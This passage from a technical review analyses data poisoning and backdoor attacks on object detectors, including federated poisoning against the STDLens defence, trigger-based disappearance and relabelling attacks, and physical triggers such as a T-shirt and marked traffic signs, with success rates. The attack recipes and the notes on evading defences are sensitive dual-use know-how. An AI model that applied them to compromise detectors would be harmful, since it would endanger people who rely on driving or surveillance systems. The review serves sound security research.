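
### Why rejecting the smaller cluster fails

Chow and colleagues compared STDLens with two older defences. Spatial clustering divides the updates into two groups and expels the clients in the smaller one. Spectral signatures, a method from image classification, removes the updates that deviate most along a main direction of variation. All three defences eventually found every malicious client, but they differed in precision, the share of expelled clients that were malicious.

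Since each defence caught all 20 malicious clients, the precision also gives the approximate number of honest clients it expelled, out of 80:

| Attack | STDLens | Spatial clustering | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-label poisoning | 1.00 (none) | 0.95 (1) | 0.53 (18) |
| Box poisoning | 1.00 (none) | 0.71 (8) | 0.26 (57) |
| Existence poisoning | 1.00 (none) | 0.53 (18) | 0.54 (17) |

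Under box poisoning, spectral signatures took 80 rounds to find all the malicious clients, and by then had removed most of the honest ones. Chow and colleagues say this is partly because, once the defence has expelled most of the malicious clients, the updates that stand out most come increasingly from honest ones.

Expelling the smaller cluster can expel honest clients even when only 20% of all clients are malicious, because only ten clients take part in each round. In round 106 of one run, six of the ten were malicious, so the four honest clients formed the smaller cluster.

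The exact probability of drawing six or more malicious clients in a round is 0.39%, so a run of 200 rounds has an average of 0.8 such rounds and a 55% chance of at least one. If the server evaluates the updates from ten rounds together, a malicious majority becomes practically impossible, because about 20 of the 100 updates are poisoned, with a standard deviation of about four.

Rounds with a malicious majority therefore can't explain most of the 18 honest clients that spatial clustering expelled under existence poisoning, because each such round puts at most four honest clients in the smaller cluster. Rounds with no malicious clients are far more common, at 9.5%. If the server still splits the ten updates from such a round into two clusters, every client in the smaller cluster is honest.

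The clustering also makes mistakes. Chow and colleagues tried three standard clustering algorithms on a round with seven honest clients and three malicious ones, and each put honest clients in the smaller group. Pooling several rounds didn't solve this, because the algorithms assigned the points between the clusters differently. The uncertain zone in STDLens addresses this problem.

The random draw of clients also affects servers that combine updates with a more robust rule than the average, such as the median. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) analyses such rules under the assumption that the number of malicious clients in each draw stays within a set limit. When ten clients are drawn, that limit can't exceed four, since five would be half. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, about 2.5% of rounds, or five in 200, include five or more of them.

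STDLens is cheap to run. It took 452 milliseconds, compared with 342 for spatial clustering and 1,423 for spectral signatures.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows about such a defence can try to look honest. Chow and colleagues tested three ways of doing so on PASCAL VOC.

In the first, a malicious client skips the poisoning at random in 5, 10 or 15% of the rounds it takes part in, so that some of its updates fall into the honest cluster. The table shows the AP for "person":

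| Attack | Honest 5% of the time | 10% | 15% | Lowest with STDLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-label poisoning | 31.83 | 32.51 | 34.40 | 51.56 |
| Box poisoning | 22.36 | 26.77 | 27.60 | 51.98 |
| Existence poisoning | 40.96 | 41.01 | 41.06 | 52.05 |

STDLens still detects malicious clients despite this disguise, because it measures consistency separately within each cluster and keeps the lower value. A client's occasional honest update goes into the other cluster, so it doesn't hide how similar the client's poisoned updates are. In the spectral-signature analysis, the disguise makes the malicious clients' updates overlap with the honest ones.

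In the second test, the malicious clients relabel people in only 80% or 60% of their images. More of their updates then fall into the uncertain zone, so STDLens needs more rounds to reach a decision. It still identified all of the malicious clients without a false alarm, and the AP for "person" was 52.09 at 80% and 51.54 at 60%. Without a defence, it was 40.03 and 46.01, so relabelling fewer images delays detection but also reduces the damage.

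In the third test, the malicious clients behave honestly for 100 rounds and then start poisoning class labels. Without a defence, the AP for "person" swings widely from then on. STDLens finds the first malicious clients in rounds 101 to 110 and has removed all of them by round 130, after which the detector recovers.

That recovery takes time. An attacker who waits until round 185 of 200 could still have clients in the federation when training ends, and the honest clients would have few rounds left to repair the damage. The server's operator could continue training or go back to an earlier version of the model, but only if they notice the attack. Chow and colleagues didn't report testing such a late start.

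The STDLens paper also doesn't report an attack on the consistency check itself. A malicious client could relabel people as potted plants in one round and as birds in the next, which might make its updates less alike. The attack would probably be weaker, since no single false class would accumulate support, but the model could still get worse at detecting people. Chow's 2023 dissertation, *Robust Learning Frameworks and Algorithms for Scalable Data Systems*, describes attacks that combine false existence, boxes and classes, but the STDLens experiments test each only on its own.

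Attackers have more options if they compute their updates directly instead of only falsifying data. In *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (2026), Zhao, Shi and colleagues designed updates that stay just inside the region a defence accepts and gradually divert the model's training. They tested these updates only on image classifiers, and aimed to lower overall accuracy rather than accuracy on a chosen class.

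### Unequal data and untested detectors

The equal, random split of the data probably helps the defence. Each client in these experiments has a small random sample of the same dataset, so honest clients change the model in similar ways. In a real federation, one client may run cameras in a warehouse where everybody wears a helmet, and another may film a beach. An honest client with unusual images could make the same correction round after round, and STDLens could wrongly flag it as malicious.

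*A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) finds that greater variation in honest clients' data also helps the attacker, who needs fewer compromised clients and is harder to identify. That study concerns attacks with a trigger, and nobody seems to have repeated Chow and colleagues' experiments with data that differs across clients.

No independent group seems to have replicated these results with the original split. Chow and colleagues write in their paper that the source code is available, but on a copy of the repository page they say only that they will release it "soon". Independent checks matter in this field. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks in federated learning, found bugs in public code that substantially inflated the reported success of attacks. It also criticises studies in which the malicious clients take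 part in every round. Chow and colleagues avoid that flaw by drawing clients at random.

Newer defences exist for image classifiers. In *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025), the robust aggregation methods all performed about equally well against label flipping, the attack most similar to class-label poisoning. The harder tests included one in which 45% of the clients were malicious and attacked only intermittently. Classifiers don't predict bounding boxes, so these results don't cover the attack that harmed the detector most.

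STDLens also reduces privacy, because the server has to inspect each client's update separately. Wei and colleagues show that someone with access to such updates can reconstruct training images, most easily in the early rounds. A hospital that joins a federation to keep its scans private might prefer a system that reveals only the sum of all updates, but STDLens couldn't work with only the sum.

Work on federated detectors continues. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that carmakers such as Toyota and Ford are exploring federated learning for uses that include object detection. HABES's *A Federated Perception Architecture for Robust Safety-Relevant Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a design for vehicles.

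Some of these federations have far fewer than 100 clients. *Evaluating Centralised and Federated Learning YOLOv8-Based Object Detection for Intelligent Transportation Systems* trained a small YOLOv8 detector on KITTI with five simulated clients and got results close to centralised training, but did not test any attacks. *Port Smart Gate Ground Scale Line Pressure Detection using Federated Learning* (2023) used data from three port gates and found the detector vulnerable to attacks with a trigger. One malicious client is a fifth of the first federation and a third of the second. If every client takes part in every round, so does the attacker, and a defence like STDLens has only three or five updates per round to cluster.

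## Poisoning that takes effect only when a trigger is present

The attacks described so far damage the detector whether or not a trigger is present. In Chow and colleagues' federated tests, the AP for "person" fell by as much as two thirds, which a developer would see by testing that class on correctly annotated images. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger to some training images and falsifies only the annotations that go with it. If the attack goes as planned, the detector scores almost as well as an unpoisoned one on test images without the trigger, even when the developer checks every class.

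Testing reveals the error only if the trigger appears in the test images. Suppose a printed pattern makes a detector miss pedestrians who wear it, and one in 1,000 test pedestrians happens to wear something similar. The attack then lowers the detector's recall for pedestrians by about 0.1%, too little for anyone to notice.

A trigger also makes the false annotations easier to learn, because they no longer contradict the correct ones. According to the analysis of the training loss, the score that minimizes the loss for a marked pedestrian is zero, even if marked pedestrians are rare. The benchmark experiments measure how close real detectors come to that score. In most of them, researchers pasted the trigger into the test images digitally, which is easier than getting a printed one in front of a camera.

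### Existence and class errors

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) set out the basic procedure, in which the attacker adds a pattern to some training images, changes their labels, and lets the victim train on the result. One of their experiments poisoned the class labels of a traffic-sign detector built on Faster R-CNN. They added small stickers, such as a yellow square, to stop signs in the training images and relabelled the signs as speed-limit signs. Later papers nevertheless usually cite *BadNets* as an attack on image classifiers, and both Chan and colleagues and Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*, present their own work as the first on object detectors. The 2022 papers added attacks on whether the detector reports an object at all, and tested on general benchmarks.

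Chan and colleagues assume an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset and has no influence on the training. Their trigger is a small chessboard, blended half and half with the image underneath. They define four attacks, all built around the class "person":

- Object generation puts the trigger at a random place and adds a "person" annotation of 30 by 60 pixels around it.
- Object disappearance puts a trigger on every person in the image and deletes those people's annotations.
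- Regional misclassification puts a trigger on every object that isn't a person and relabels it "person", leaving the box alone.
- Global misclassification puts one trigger in the top-left corner of the image and relabels every object "person".

The table gives attack success rates. For the generation attack, the rate is the share of triggers on which the detector reported a person. For the other attacks, it is the share of relevant objects that vanished or were classified as "person". A detection counts only if its confidence and IoU are both above 0.5, so a person whose confidence drops from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as vanished.

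| Attack | Images poisoned | Trigger, in pixels | Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, PASCAL VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 10% | 9 × 9 | 98.1% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Disappearance | 20% | 29 × 29 | 67.3% | 80.0% | 55.3% | 57.4% |
| Regional misclassification | 30% | 29 × 29 | 88.2% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 59.4% |
| Global misclassification | 30% | 49 × 49 | 61.5% | 47.4% | 75.7% | 48.5% |

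The generation attack worked best, with the smallest trigger and the fewest poisoned images. According to the analysis of the training loss, this attack needs the falsely annotated patches to have a rare feature, which the chessboard provides. The false "person" boxes had an average confidence above 0.95. Chan and colleagues suggest that disappearance is harder because the detector has to learn both what the trigger looks like and that it cancels the features of a person. The chessboard made unpoisoned detectors miss fewer than 5% of people, so the disappearance attack doesn't work simply by covering people up.

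Global misclassification is harder than regional misclassification because the trigger can be far from the objects it should affect. According to the paper, the global attack succeeded less often than the regional one in every matching test, but both have a success rate of 75.7% for YOLOv3 on PASCAL VOC. One of the two figures may be a misprint.

The attacker has some freedom in choosing the trigger. Everyday pictures such as a watermelon worked about as well as the chessboard, and so did a trigger at a random position on the object. Regional misclassification still worked reasonably well with a trigger of 5 by 5 pixels. Every attack except disappearance still worked when the trigger was faded to 10% opacity.

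The success of the disappearance attack also depends on how many objects of the target class the dataset contains. When Chan and colleagues changed the target class from "person" to "sheep", which is much rarer, they poisoned only 1% of the images for this attack, and its success rate fell to 37.2%. The other three attacks still reached 98.7%, 85.2% and 69.4%, because they can use images without any sheep.

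### What survives further training

Many developers download a detector trained on a large dataset and fine-tune it on a smaller one of their own. If the large dataset was poisoned, fine-tuning might remove the backdoor. Chan and colleagues tested this by training on poisoned COCO images and then fine-tuning on clean PASCAL VOC images.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN, before | Faster R-CNN, after | YOLOv3, before | YOLOv3, after |
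|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 95.4% | 93.8% | 95.8% | 92.1% |
| Disappearance | 80.0% | 63.0% | 57.4% | 50.9% |
| Regional misclassification | 62.8% | 18.1% | 59.4% | 17.6% |
| Global misclassification | 47.4% | 13.9% | 48.5% | 14.5% |

The rates before fine-tuning come from COCO test images and those after it from PASCAL VOC, so small differences mean little. However, both existence errors mostly survived fine-tuning while both class errors mostly disappeared, and that difference is much too large for the change in test images to explain.

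Chan and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the two datasets define some classes. PASCAL VOC's "tv" class includes computer monitors and laptops, which COCO doesn't count as televisions. After fine-tuning, the trigger made the model label only 5% of televisions as people, compared with 38% of cars. A backdoor that relabels objects depends on the features of the original class, which fine-tuning changes. The generation attack doesn't depend on any other object, and the disappearance attack depends only on people, whom both datasets annotate.

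### Making any object disappear

BadDet's disappearance attack hides only people from the detector, whereas Luo and colleagues wanted a trigger that would hide an object of any class. They put a white patch covering 1% of the object's box in the centre of randomly chosen objects, and set the width and height of each of those objects' annotated boxes to zero. The poisoning rate was 5%.

They describe this as removing the boxes, but the annotation stays in the dataset with its class and centre. The effect is the same as removal if the training program discards boxes with no area. If it keeps them, each such box has an IoU of zero with every candidate, so the object mostly counts as background. However, Faster R-CNN assigns each annotation its best-fitting anchor, which could still produce odd matches.

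Luo and colleagues measured success by mAP on COCO images in which every object carried the patch. Sparse R-CNN and TOOD are newer detectors.

| Detector | Ordinary images, unpoisoned | Ordinary images, poisoned | Patched images, unpoisoned | Patched images, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 36.9 | 35.2 | 10.6 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| TOOD | 41.7 | 41.1 | 39.2 | 13.5 |

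The patch alone lowered an unpoisoned detector's accuracy by 2 to 4 points, so most of the drop comes from the poisoning. Poisoning reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most one point. A higher poisoning rate strengthened the attack but reduced accuracy on ordinary images more. Three other trigger patterns worked slightly better than the white patch.

Luo and colleagues expect human reviewers to overlook the missing boxes because annotators often miss objects anyway, as the audits of COCO confirm. But a white square in the middle of a bear is unusual in a photograph, and a reviewer who noticed two or three such squares would see that the affected objects never have a box.

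### Correct annotations, altered images

*Attacking by Aligning* avoids that inconsistency because its annotations stay correct. To make objects disappear, Cheng and colleagues scatter five small patches of random noise over the background of each poisoned image, away from all annotated boxes. The patches contain no objects, so they need no annotations. The detector learns that a region with this pattern contains no object, and the attacker can later hide an object by putting the pattern on it.

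In a generation attack, the attacker places the patch in the centre of every training object of one class. Cheng and colleagues chose hair dryers, which appear in about 190 of COCO's training images (0.16%). The detector learns to associate the patch with hair dryers and later reports a hair dryer wherever the patch appears.

| Detector | Images poisoned for disappearance | Disappearance | Generation |
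|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10% | 93.5% | 99.1% |
| YOLOv8 | 10% | 85.9% | 96.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 77.0% | 91.9% |
| DETR | 100% | 50.7% | 94.2% |

To exclude ordinary misses, these rates count only objects that are at least five times as wide and as tall as the patch and that the same detector found without it. The patch caused an unpoisoned detector to miss between 1.6% and 6.6% of objects.

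The paper's headline success rate, above 92% with 5% of the images poisoned, applies to YOLOv3. With 1% poisoned, the rate fell to 43.9%. For Faster R-CNN and DETR, the researchers altered every training image, which requires control of the whole dataset. They may have done this because both detectors give the background little weight in training, so they learn slowly from patches there.

The generation attack needs so few images because hair dryers are rare in the training data. If every one of them carries the patch, the detector may not learn to recognize hair dryers without it. Missing ordinary hair dryers would barely lower mAP, which is averaged over 80 classes. In the main tests, the poisoned detectors' mAP was within a point of the unpoisoned detectors'. When the researchers varied the attack's settings on YOLOv3, mAP was up to 2.3 points lower.

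A single detector can contain two backdoors. When one trigger pattern made objects disappear and another generated false objects, the success rates were 92.0% for disappearance and 98.7% for generation. After fine-tuning on 21,000 clean images, disappearance remained above 90% and generation near 100%, similar to the results for BadDet's existence errors.

### Choosing the error during the attack

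An attacker who poisons a dataset must normally choose in advance which error the trigger will cause. Lu and colleagues remove this limit in *AnywhereDoor*, but they assume the attacker has complete control of the training. A small second network, the trigger generator, takes the desired error as input and produces a faint pattern of 30 by 30 pixels, which the attacker tiles over the whole image. The attacker trains the generator and the detector together and poisons half of each batch.

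The attacker can then make all objects or only those of one class disappear, relabel all objects or turn one class into another, or add false boxes. The paper counts 384 possible errors for PASCAL VOC's 20 classes and 6,324 for COCO's 80. The correct totals are 403 and 6,403, since K classes allow K(K − 1) ways to turn one into another, whereas the paper uses (K − 1)². The detector couldn't learn a separate trigger for each error, so the generator builds every trigger from two parts, one for the classes to remove and one for the classes to add. For example, turning people into buses means removing "person" and adding "bus".

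| Dataset and detector | Remove all | Remove one class | Relabel all | Turn one class into another | Add boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, Faster R-CNN | 97.5% | 86.2% | 97.8% | 80.6% | 88.8% |
| PASCAL VOC, DETR | 96.6% | 91.1% | 99.6% | 83.0% | 98.3% |
| PASCAL VOC, YOLOv3 | 99.9% | 97.5% | 95.6% | 52.2% | 50.7% |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 97.1% | 54.1% | 98.9% | 58.0% | 98.1% |
| COCO, DETR | 94.9% | 55.5% | 98.6% | 59.6% | 99.3% |
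| COCO, YOLOv3 | 96.5% | 54.7% | 79.6% | 31.4% | 49.0% |

Errors that affect a single class are much harder to produce on COCO. Lu and colleagues also tested turning one class into another on only five classes (people, cars, buses, bicycles and motorbikes), so the rates for that attack cover less than the totals suggest. Still, the generator reached 80.6% on this task with Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, compared with 9.7% for separate triggers in the style of *BadNets*. HKU-TASR, the University of Hong Kong group behind the work, has released the code and the poisoned detectors.

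### Moving the box

None of *AnywhereDoor*'s attacks moves or resizes a real object's box. To add boxes, the attacker copies each annotation, then shifts and resizes the copy. The original stays in place, so the error is false object presence. Lu and colleagues leave control over the size and position of real objects' boxes to future work.

In *Phantom*, Huo, Ran and colleagues (2026) test a backdoor that moves bounding boxes. Their trigger is an arrangement of ordinary objects, such as a person partly overlapping a sheep. In a poisoned image, the sheep keeps its correct annotation and gets a second "sheep" annotation, shifted to the right and overlapping the first. There are at most a tenth as many poisoned images as clean ones. Zhao and colleagues also use arrangements as triggers, in their case people with umbrellas, but to cause disappearance and misclassification.

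These annotations alone would probably teach the detector to output two boxes. Huo and colleagues therefore add a term to the training loss that pushes the trigger object's confidence score above the victim's, and the victim's above the target class's. Non-maximum suppression selects boxes by confidence, so controlling the order of the scores lets an attacker influence which box is kept. The attack succeeds if the correct box is missing and a box with the right class appears at the chosen offset.

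It did so in 78.5 to 83.1% of the tests on COCO, with four YOLO versions from YOLOv8 to YOLOv12, and in 92.8 to 94.8% on PASCAL VOC. The COCO figures probably rest on few examples. Every COCO success rate in the supplement to *Phantom*, across all its attacks, is a multiple of 1/65 (83.1% is 54/65), which suggests a test of 65 objects. At that size, a rate of 83% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so the differences on COCO are too small to rank the YOLO versions.

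The attack also caused a noticeable drop in AP for the victim class, of 10 to 12 points on COCO, although mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell by at most 0.6 points. People sometimes stand in front of sheep in ordinary photographs, so a developer's test images can contain the trigger by chance. An arrangement of common objects needs no printed patch, but it hides the damage less reliably than a pattern that only the attacker uses.

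The attack doesn't work on detectors without non-maximum suppression, such as DETR, and presumably not on the one-to-one output layer of YOLO26 either. Huo and colleagues also mention strong results on an unnamed transformer-based detector, which seems inconsistent with this limit unless that detector used non-maximum suppression. They say that changing the suppression rule doesn't help much, because the common variants still compare overlapping boxes by confidence. The supplement describes those variants but gives no success rates for them.

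*Phantom* provides little evidence about whether false box annotations are enough on their own, because the attacker also changes the loss. The strongest evidence that such annotations can do harm still comes from Chow and colleagues' federated learning experiments, which used no trigger.

Altered boxes also have a defensive use. A company that offers a detector as an online service risks having a customer train a copy on its outputs. Koda and Morikawa (2024), in *Bounding-box Watermarking*, propose that the service slightly change some of the boxes it returns, which poisons the copy's training data. The copy learns the alteration as a backdoor, and the company can later test a suspected copy for it.

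### What the success rates leave out

In *BadDet+*, Dunnett and colleagues retested several of these attacks under one protocol and found most of them weaker than expected from their success rates. They placed a blue square, with sides 10% as long as the object's shorter side, in the centre of one COCO object at a time. For relabelled objects, they checked whether the detector reported the false class and whether it still reported the true one.

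| Attack and measure | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling: false class detected | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Relabelling: true class still detected | 75.9% | 44.7% | 58.3% |
| Deleted boxes: object vanished | 35.1% | 39.7% | 97.4% |
| Zero-size boxes: object vanished | 28.7% | 44.4% | 97.9% |
| Clean-label, triggers of one size: object vanished | 33.4% | 38.2% | 32.2% |
| Clean-label, triggers of random sizes: object vanished | 55.2% | 61.9% | 79.9% |

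Relabelling was almost perfect by the usual measure, but the detector also drew a box with the true class on 45 to 76% of the objects. Whether such an attack matters depends on how the rest of the system handles two labels for the same object. A car that brakes for anything labelled "person" would still brake for a pedestrian whom the detector also labels a potted plant, but a door that opens for anyone on a list of authorised people would open for an unauthorised person whom the detector also labels as someone on the list.

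The false-class rate for Faster R-CNN is also far above the 62.8% that Chan and colleagues reported for the same attack and dataset. The choice of objects probably accounts for much of the gap. Dunnett and colleagues excluded objects with a shorter side below 40 pixels, because the trigger would measure less than 4 pixels on them. Chan and colleagues included small objects, which they gave as the reason for their lower rates on COCO.

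mAP can hide a successful disappearance attack on one class and exaggerate the effect of an attack on all classes. When Chan and colleagues put triggers on all the people in PASCAL VOC's test images, Faster R-CNN's AP for "person" fell from 76.6 to 27.1, but its mAP fell only from 76.7 to 74.5. In the retest of Luo and colleagues' attack, Faster R-CNN's mAP was only 3.75, which suggests that nearly every object had disappeared. When Dunnett and colleagues counted objects, 44% had. The detector often drew duplicate boxes or a stray box beside the object, which lower precision without hiding anything. Dunnett and colleagues trace these boxes to the zero-size annotations. The two measurements aren't quite comparable, because the mAP comes from images with a trigger on every object and the count from images with one trigger each, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

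The attack's success also depends on the size of the trigger. Cheng and colleagues trained and tested with patches of a single size. When Dunnett and colleagues did the same with Faster R-CNN, 61.8% of the objects vanished, but only 38.2% did when the patch scaled with the object. Training with patches of random sizes removed the difference, so an attacker can easily fix this weakness. But the original success rate overstates how well the original attack would work on objects at varying distances.

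*AnywhereDoor*'s success rates have similar gaps, as its pseudocode shows. When the attack aims to turn one class into another, Lu and colleagues count a success if a box with the false class appears, even if the true class remains. When it aims to change all classes, an object that vanishes counts as relabelled. When it aims to add boxes, an image counts as a success if it has at least one more box than before, anywhere in the image. The confidence threshold is 0.3, compared with 0.5 in *BadDet*, so a person whose score falls to 0.4 counts as vanished in *BadDet* but not in *AnywhereDoor*.

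### Whether poisoned data is enough

The *BadDet+* attack adds a penalty to the loss, as *Phantom* does, so its attacker also has to control the training. For every prediction that overlaps closely with an object carrying the trigger, the penalty is

−log(1 − σ(z − τ))

where z is the network's raw output for the true class, τ is a threshold and σ is the function that turns raw outputs into values between 0 and 1. If z is 3 above the threshold, the penalty is about 3.05, and training pushes the output down hard. If z is 3 below, the penalty is 0.05 and has almost no effect. The penalty applies to each overlapping prediction separately, so the detector can't keep a spare box with the true class. The annotations then decide whether the object vanishes or takes the false class.

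With half of the training images poisoned, the attack made all three detectors miss 97 to 98% of the COCO objects. When the attack aimed to change the objects' labels instead, the detectors assigned the false class to at least 97% of the objects and still assigned the true class to 3% or fewer.

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that attackers who only poison data can't reliably produce strong backdoors in detectors. They tested this by raising the poisoning rate as high as possible on a dataset of traffic signs. More poisoning modestly improved attacks that delete boxes but substantially reduced ordinary accuracy. In relabelling attacks, FCOS and Faster R-CNN still assigned some signs their true class at a poisoning rate of 100%.

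The conclusion seems right for those two detectors, at least for attacks meant to hide objects of any class, but it is too broad for detectors in general. Deleting boxes was enough to make DINO miss 97% of the triggered COCO objects. On the traffic signs, deletion made DINO miss 94% of the objects when the trigger was in the same position as in training, and 87% when its position was random. Relabelling worked on YOLOv5 without any penalty. With a fixed trigger position, the false class appeared on 97% of the signs and the true class remained on only 3%. Adding the *BadDet+* penalty made the attack less effective, changing these figures to 92% and 8%.

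The drop in ordinary accuracy matters as much as the success rate, because a backdoor is supposed to go unnoticed in testing. Deleting boxes lowered DINO's mAP on COCO from 50.4 to 38.0, which any developer who compared it with the published score would notice. On the traffic signs, mAP fell only from 59.3 to about 56. The penalty also lowered DINO's mAP on COCO, by about 6 points.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The *BadDet+* attack poisoned 50% of the images, while the older attacks ran at their default rates. Dunnett and colleagues give the zero-size attack's rate as 25%, but Luo and colleagues used 5% in their main experiments. The comparison also leaves out BadDet's original disappearance attack, which hides only one class, so Chan and colleagues' rates of 57 to 80% on COCO still stand for that case. Learning to hide marked people may well be easier than learning to hide marked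 objects of 80 kinds.

It is still unclear why DINO was more vulnerable to deletion than FCOS and Faster R-CNN on both traffic signs and COCO. The cause could be matching, which gives an object one prediction in DINO and several in the other two, but no experiment has isolated this difference. Faster R-CNN also samples its background anchors, so it rarely trains on any particular deleted object, whereas FCOS has no such sampling. This could make Faster R-CNN more resistant than FCOS, which fits the results on traffic signs, where deletion with a fixed trigger position made 59% of the objects vanish from FCOS's output but only 4% from Faster R-CNN's. It doesn't fit the results on COCO, where the rates were 35% for FCOS and 40% for Faster R-CNN.

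### Detectors that take class names as text

Open-vocabulary detectors take class names as text, so a user can ask for objects that are absent from the training annotations. Developers can adapt such a detector without changing its weights by training a small set of extra input vectors, called prompts, that accompany the image and text.

Raj and Arora (2025) attack this step in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*. Their attacker trains the prompts and the trigger together, gradually shrinking the trigger from a large starting size. Objects with the trigger then disappear or take a false class. On ordinary images from the dataset in question, the detector is more accurate with the poisoned prompts than without any prompts, so a user who tests them has a good reason to keep them. As in *AnywhereDoor* and *Phantom*, the attacker supplies something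 already trained. Someone who can only falsify annotations has no such control over the prompts or the trigger.

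## Tests with real objects and driving systems

Researchers who paste a trigger into a test image choose its size, position and brightness. A physical trigger filmed by a camera looks smaller with distance and can be tilted, creased or in shadow. In a car, other software also processes the detector's boxes, for example to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the car acts on the results. Most tests with real objects concern backdoor attacks. Class-wide poisoning has no trigger, so ordinary benchmark photographs already show how it works on camera images.

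### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) used a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, which cost about $3.50 online, as the trigger for existence poisoning. They filmed three volunteers, drew boxes around everybody except the person in the blue shirt, and added 502 of these frames to PASCAL VOC's training images, about 3% of the total. Another 50 frames covered poor light and long distances. People who wore the same shirt in black or yellow kept their boxes, which trained the detector to react only to the blue version.

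The test used 19 phone videos (about 11,800 frames) shot in places such as a corridor, the entrance of an underground car park, a basketball court and a crowded cafeteria. The people wearing the blue shirt in these videos don't appear in the training images. The attack succeeds in a frame if the detector draws no box on the wearer with an IoU of at least 0.5.

Ma and colleagues tried three kinds of attack, in which the attacker supplies only the data, trains the detector for the victim, or publishes a poisoned detector that the victim retrains. The averages below cover 16 videos and exclude the two from the cafeteria and one in which everybody walks away from the camera.

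| Detector | Route | Frames in which the wearer vanished |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Data only | 97.9% |
| YOLOv4 | Data only | 98.6% |
| CenterNet (one-stage) | Data only | 99.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | Data only | 14.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | Attacker trains the detector | 94.0% |
| CenterNet | Victim retrains a poisoned detector | 78.5% |

The 14.3% for Faster R-CNN comes mostly from two of the 16 videos, both filmed at the car park, with rates of 81% and 89%. The other 14 average 4%. Ma and colleagues attribute Faster R-CNN's resistance to its random sampling of background anchors, which is consistent with the analysis of the training loss. Poisoning more images might have made the attack more effective, since BadDet's disappearance attack did much better with 20% of the images poisoned.

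An attacker who controls training can get around the sampling. Ma and colleagues deliberately labelled anchors on the wearer as background. They also added a loss term that makes the network's features for the wearer resemble those for the same image with the wearer covered by a grey block.

On the third route, the victim retrained CenterNet to recognise elephants and stop signs as well. Afterwards, the backdoor's success rate remained at 100% in the four videos where the wearer stayed within 2 metres of the camera, but fell to an average of 71% in the other 12.

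Distance and light also affected the original attack. Without the 50 extra training frames, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 86% of frames instead of 98%, and in only 58% of frames in one of the basketball court videos.

The wearer also has to face the camera. When the bear was out of sight, the detector missed the person in fewer than 1% of frames. Yet the attack on CenterNet has a success rate of 100% in a video where the wearer turns all the way round, so the rates presumably exclude frames in which the bear is out of sight. A blue shirt with a different picture accidentally hid its wearer from the detector in 14.5% of the frames of one extra video and in almost none of the frames of two others.

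The longest distance in these videos was 10 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers that in 0.7 seconds, so the results are more relevant to surveillance cameras than to driving.

*TransCAB* used the same kind of shirt, with poisoned images whose annotations look correct until the training program shrinks the images. Its attacker also controls only the data. In tests on 16 real videos with 10,798 frames, 20 poisoned images out of 14,041 (0.14%) were enough to hide the wearer from YOLOv4 in more than 80% of frames on average.

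Results varied widely with the choice of those 20 images. One random set reached 94% and another only 59%, and the weaker set had more pictures of people with their backs to the camera. Three sets of mostly front-facing pictures, spread evenly over the scenes, reached 90 to 94%. At the same poisoning rate, poisoning with images that worked on YOLOv4 hid the wearer from YOLOv3 in 86% of frames, but from CenterNet in only 36%. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, YOLOv4 and CenterNet both missed the wearer about 98% of the time.

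*TransCAB* also includes an attack that makes detectors label the wearer as a dining table. Faster R-CNN was the most vulnerable, with a success rate of about 93% from 20 poisoned images, while the rate for CenterNet stayed below 80% even with 0.5% of the images poisoned. Faster R-CNN had largely resisted the attack that hides a person, even with some 500 poisoned images. This difference matches the prediction from the training loss. However, *TransCAB*'s definition of success leaves unclear whether a correct "person" box may remain beside the false one.

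### Traffic signs on real roads

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, filmed objects with physical triggers from drones and moving cars. They report that the usual method, pasting triggers into training images, doesn't produce effective attacks on detectors in the real world, although it does on classifiers. Their alternative, Morph, also changes only the training data. It fills empty parts of the images with extra objects and uses a collection of pictures of real triggers.

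Doan and colleagues' project page shows class-label tests in which a trigger makes the detector label give-way signs and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs, and cars as motorcycles. In the existence tests, they make the detector miss five kinds of sign, including stop and give-way signs.

Dunnett and colleagues used the traffic-sign recordings to test other attacks. They trained detectors on Mapillary street images with blue squares pasted onto the signs, then tested them on the recordings of signs with real triggers. The table gives the share of physical signs with each outcome when the triggers were in the positions used in training. BadDet, Morph and the box-deletion attack require changing only the training data, while BadDet+ also changes the training loss.

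| Attack and outcome | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDet: false class detected | 79.8% | 94.1% | 79.8% | 82.1% |
| BadDet: true class still detected | 81.2% | 99.0% | 22.2% | 21.8% |
| Morph: false class detected | 76.7% | 75.7% | 42.1% | 73.7% |
| Morph: true class still detected | 82.7% | 84.0% | 34.3% | 30.1% |
| BadDet+: false class detected | 85.2% | 89.8% | 81.5% | 67.7% |
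| BadDet+: true class still detected | 44.4% | 26.8% | 18.5% | 30.9% |
| Deleted boxes: sign vanished | 14.5% | 0.5% | 70.3% | 35.5% |
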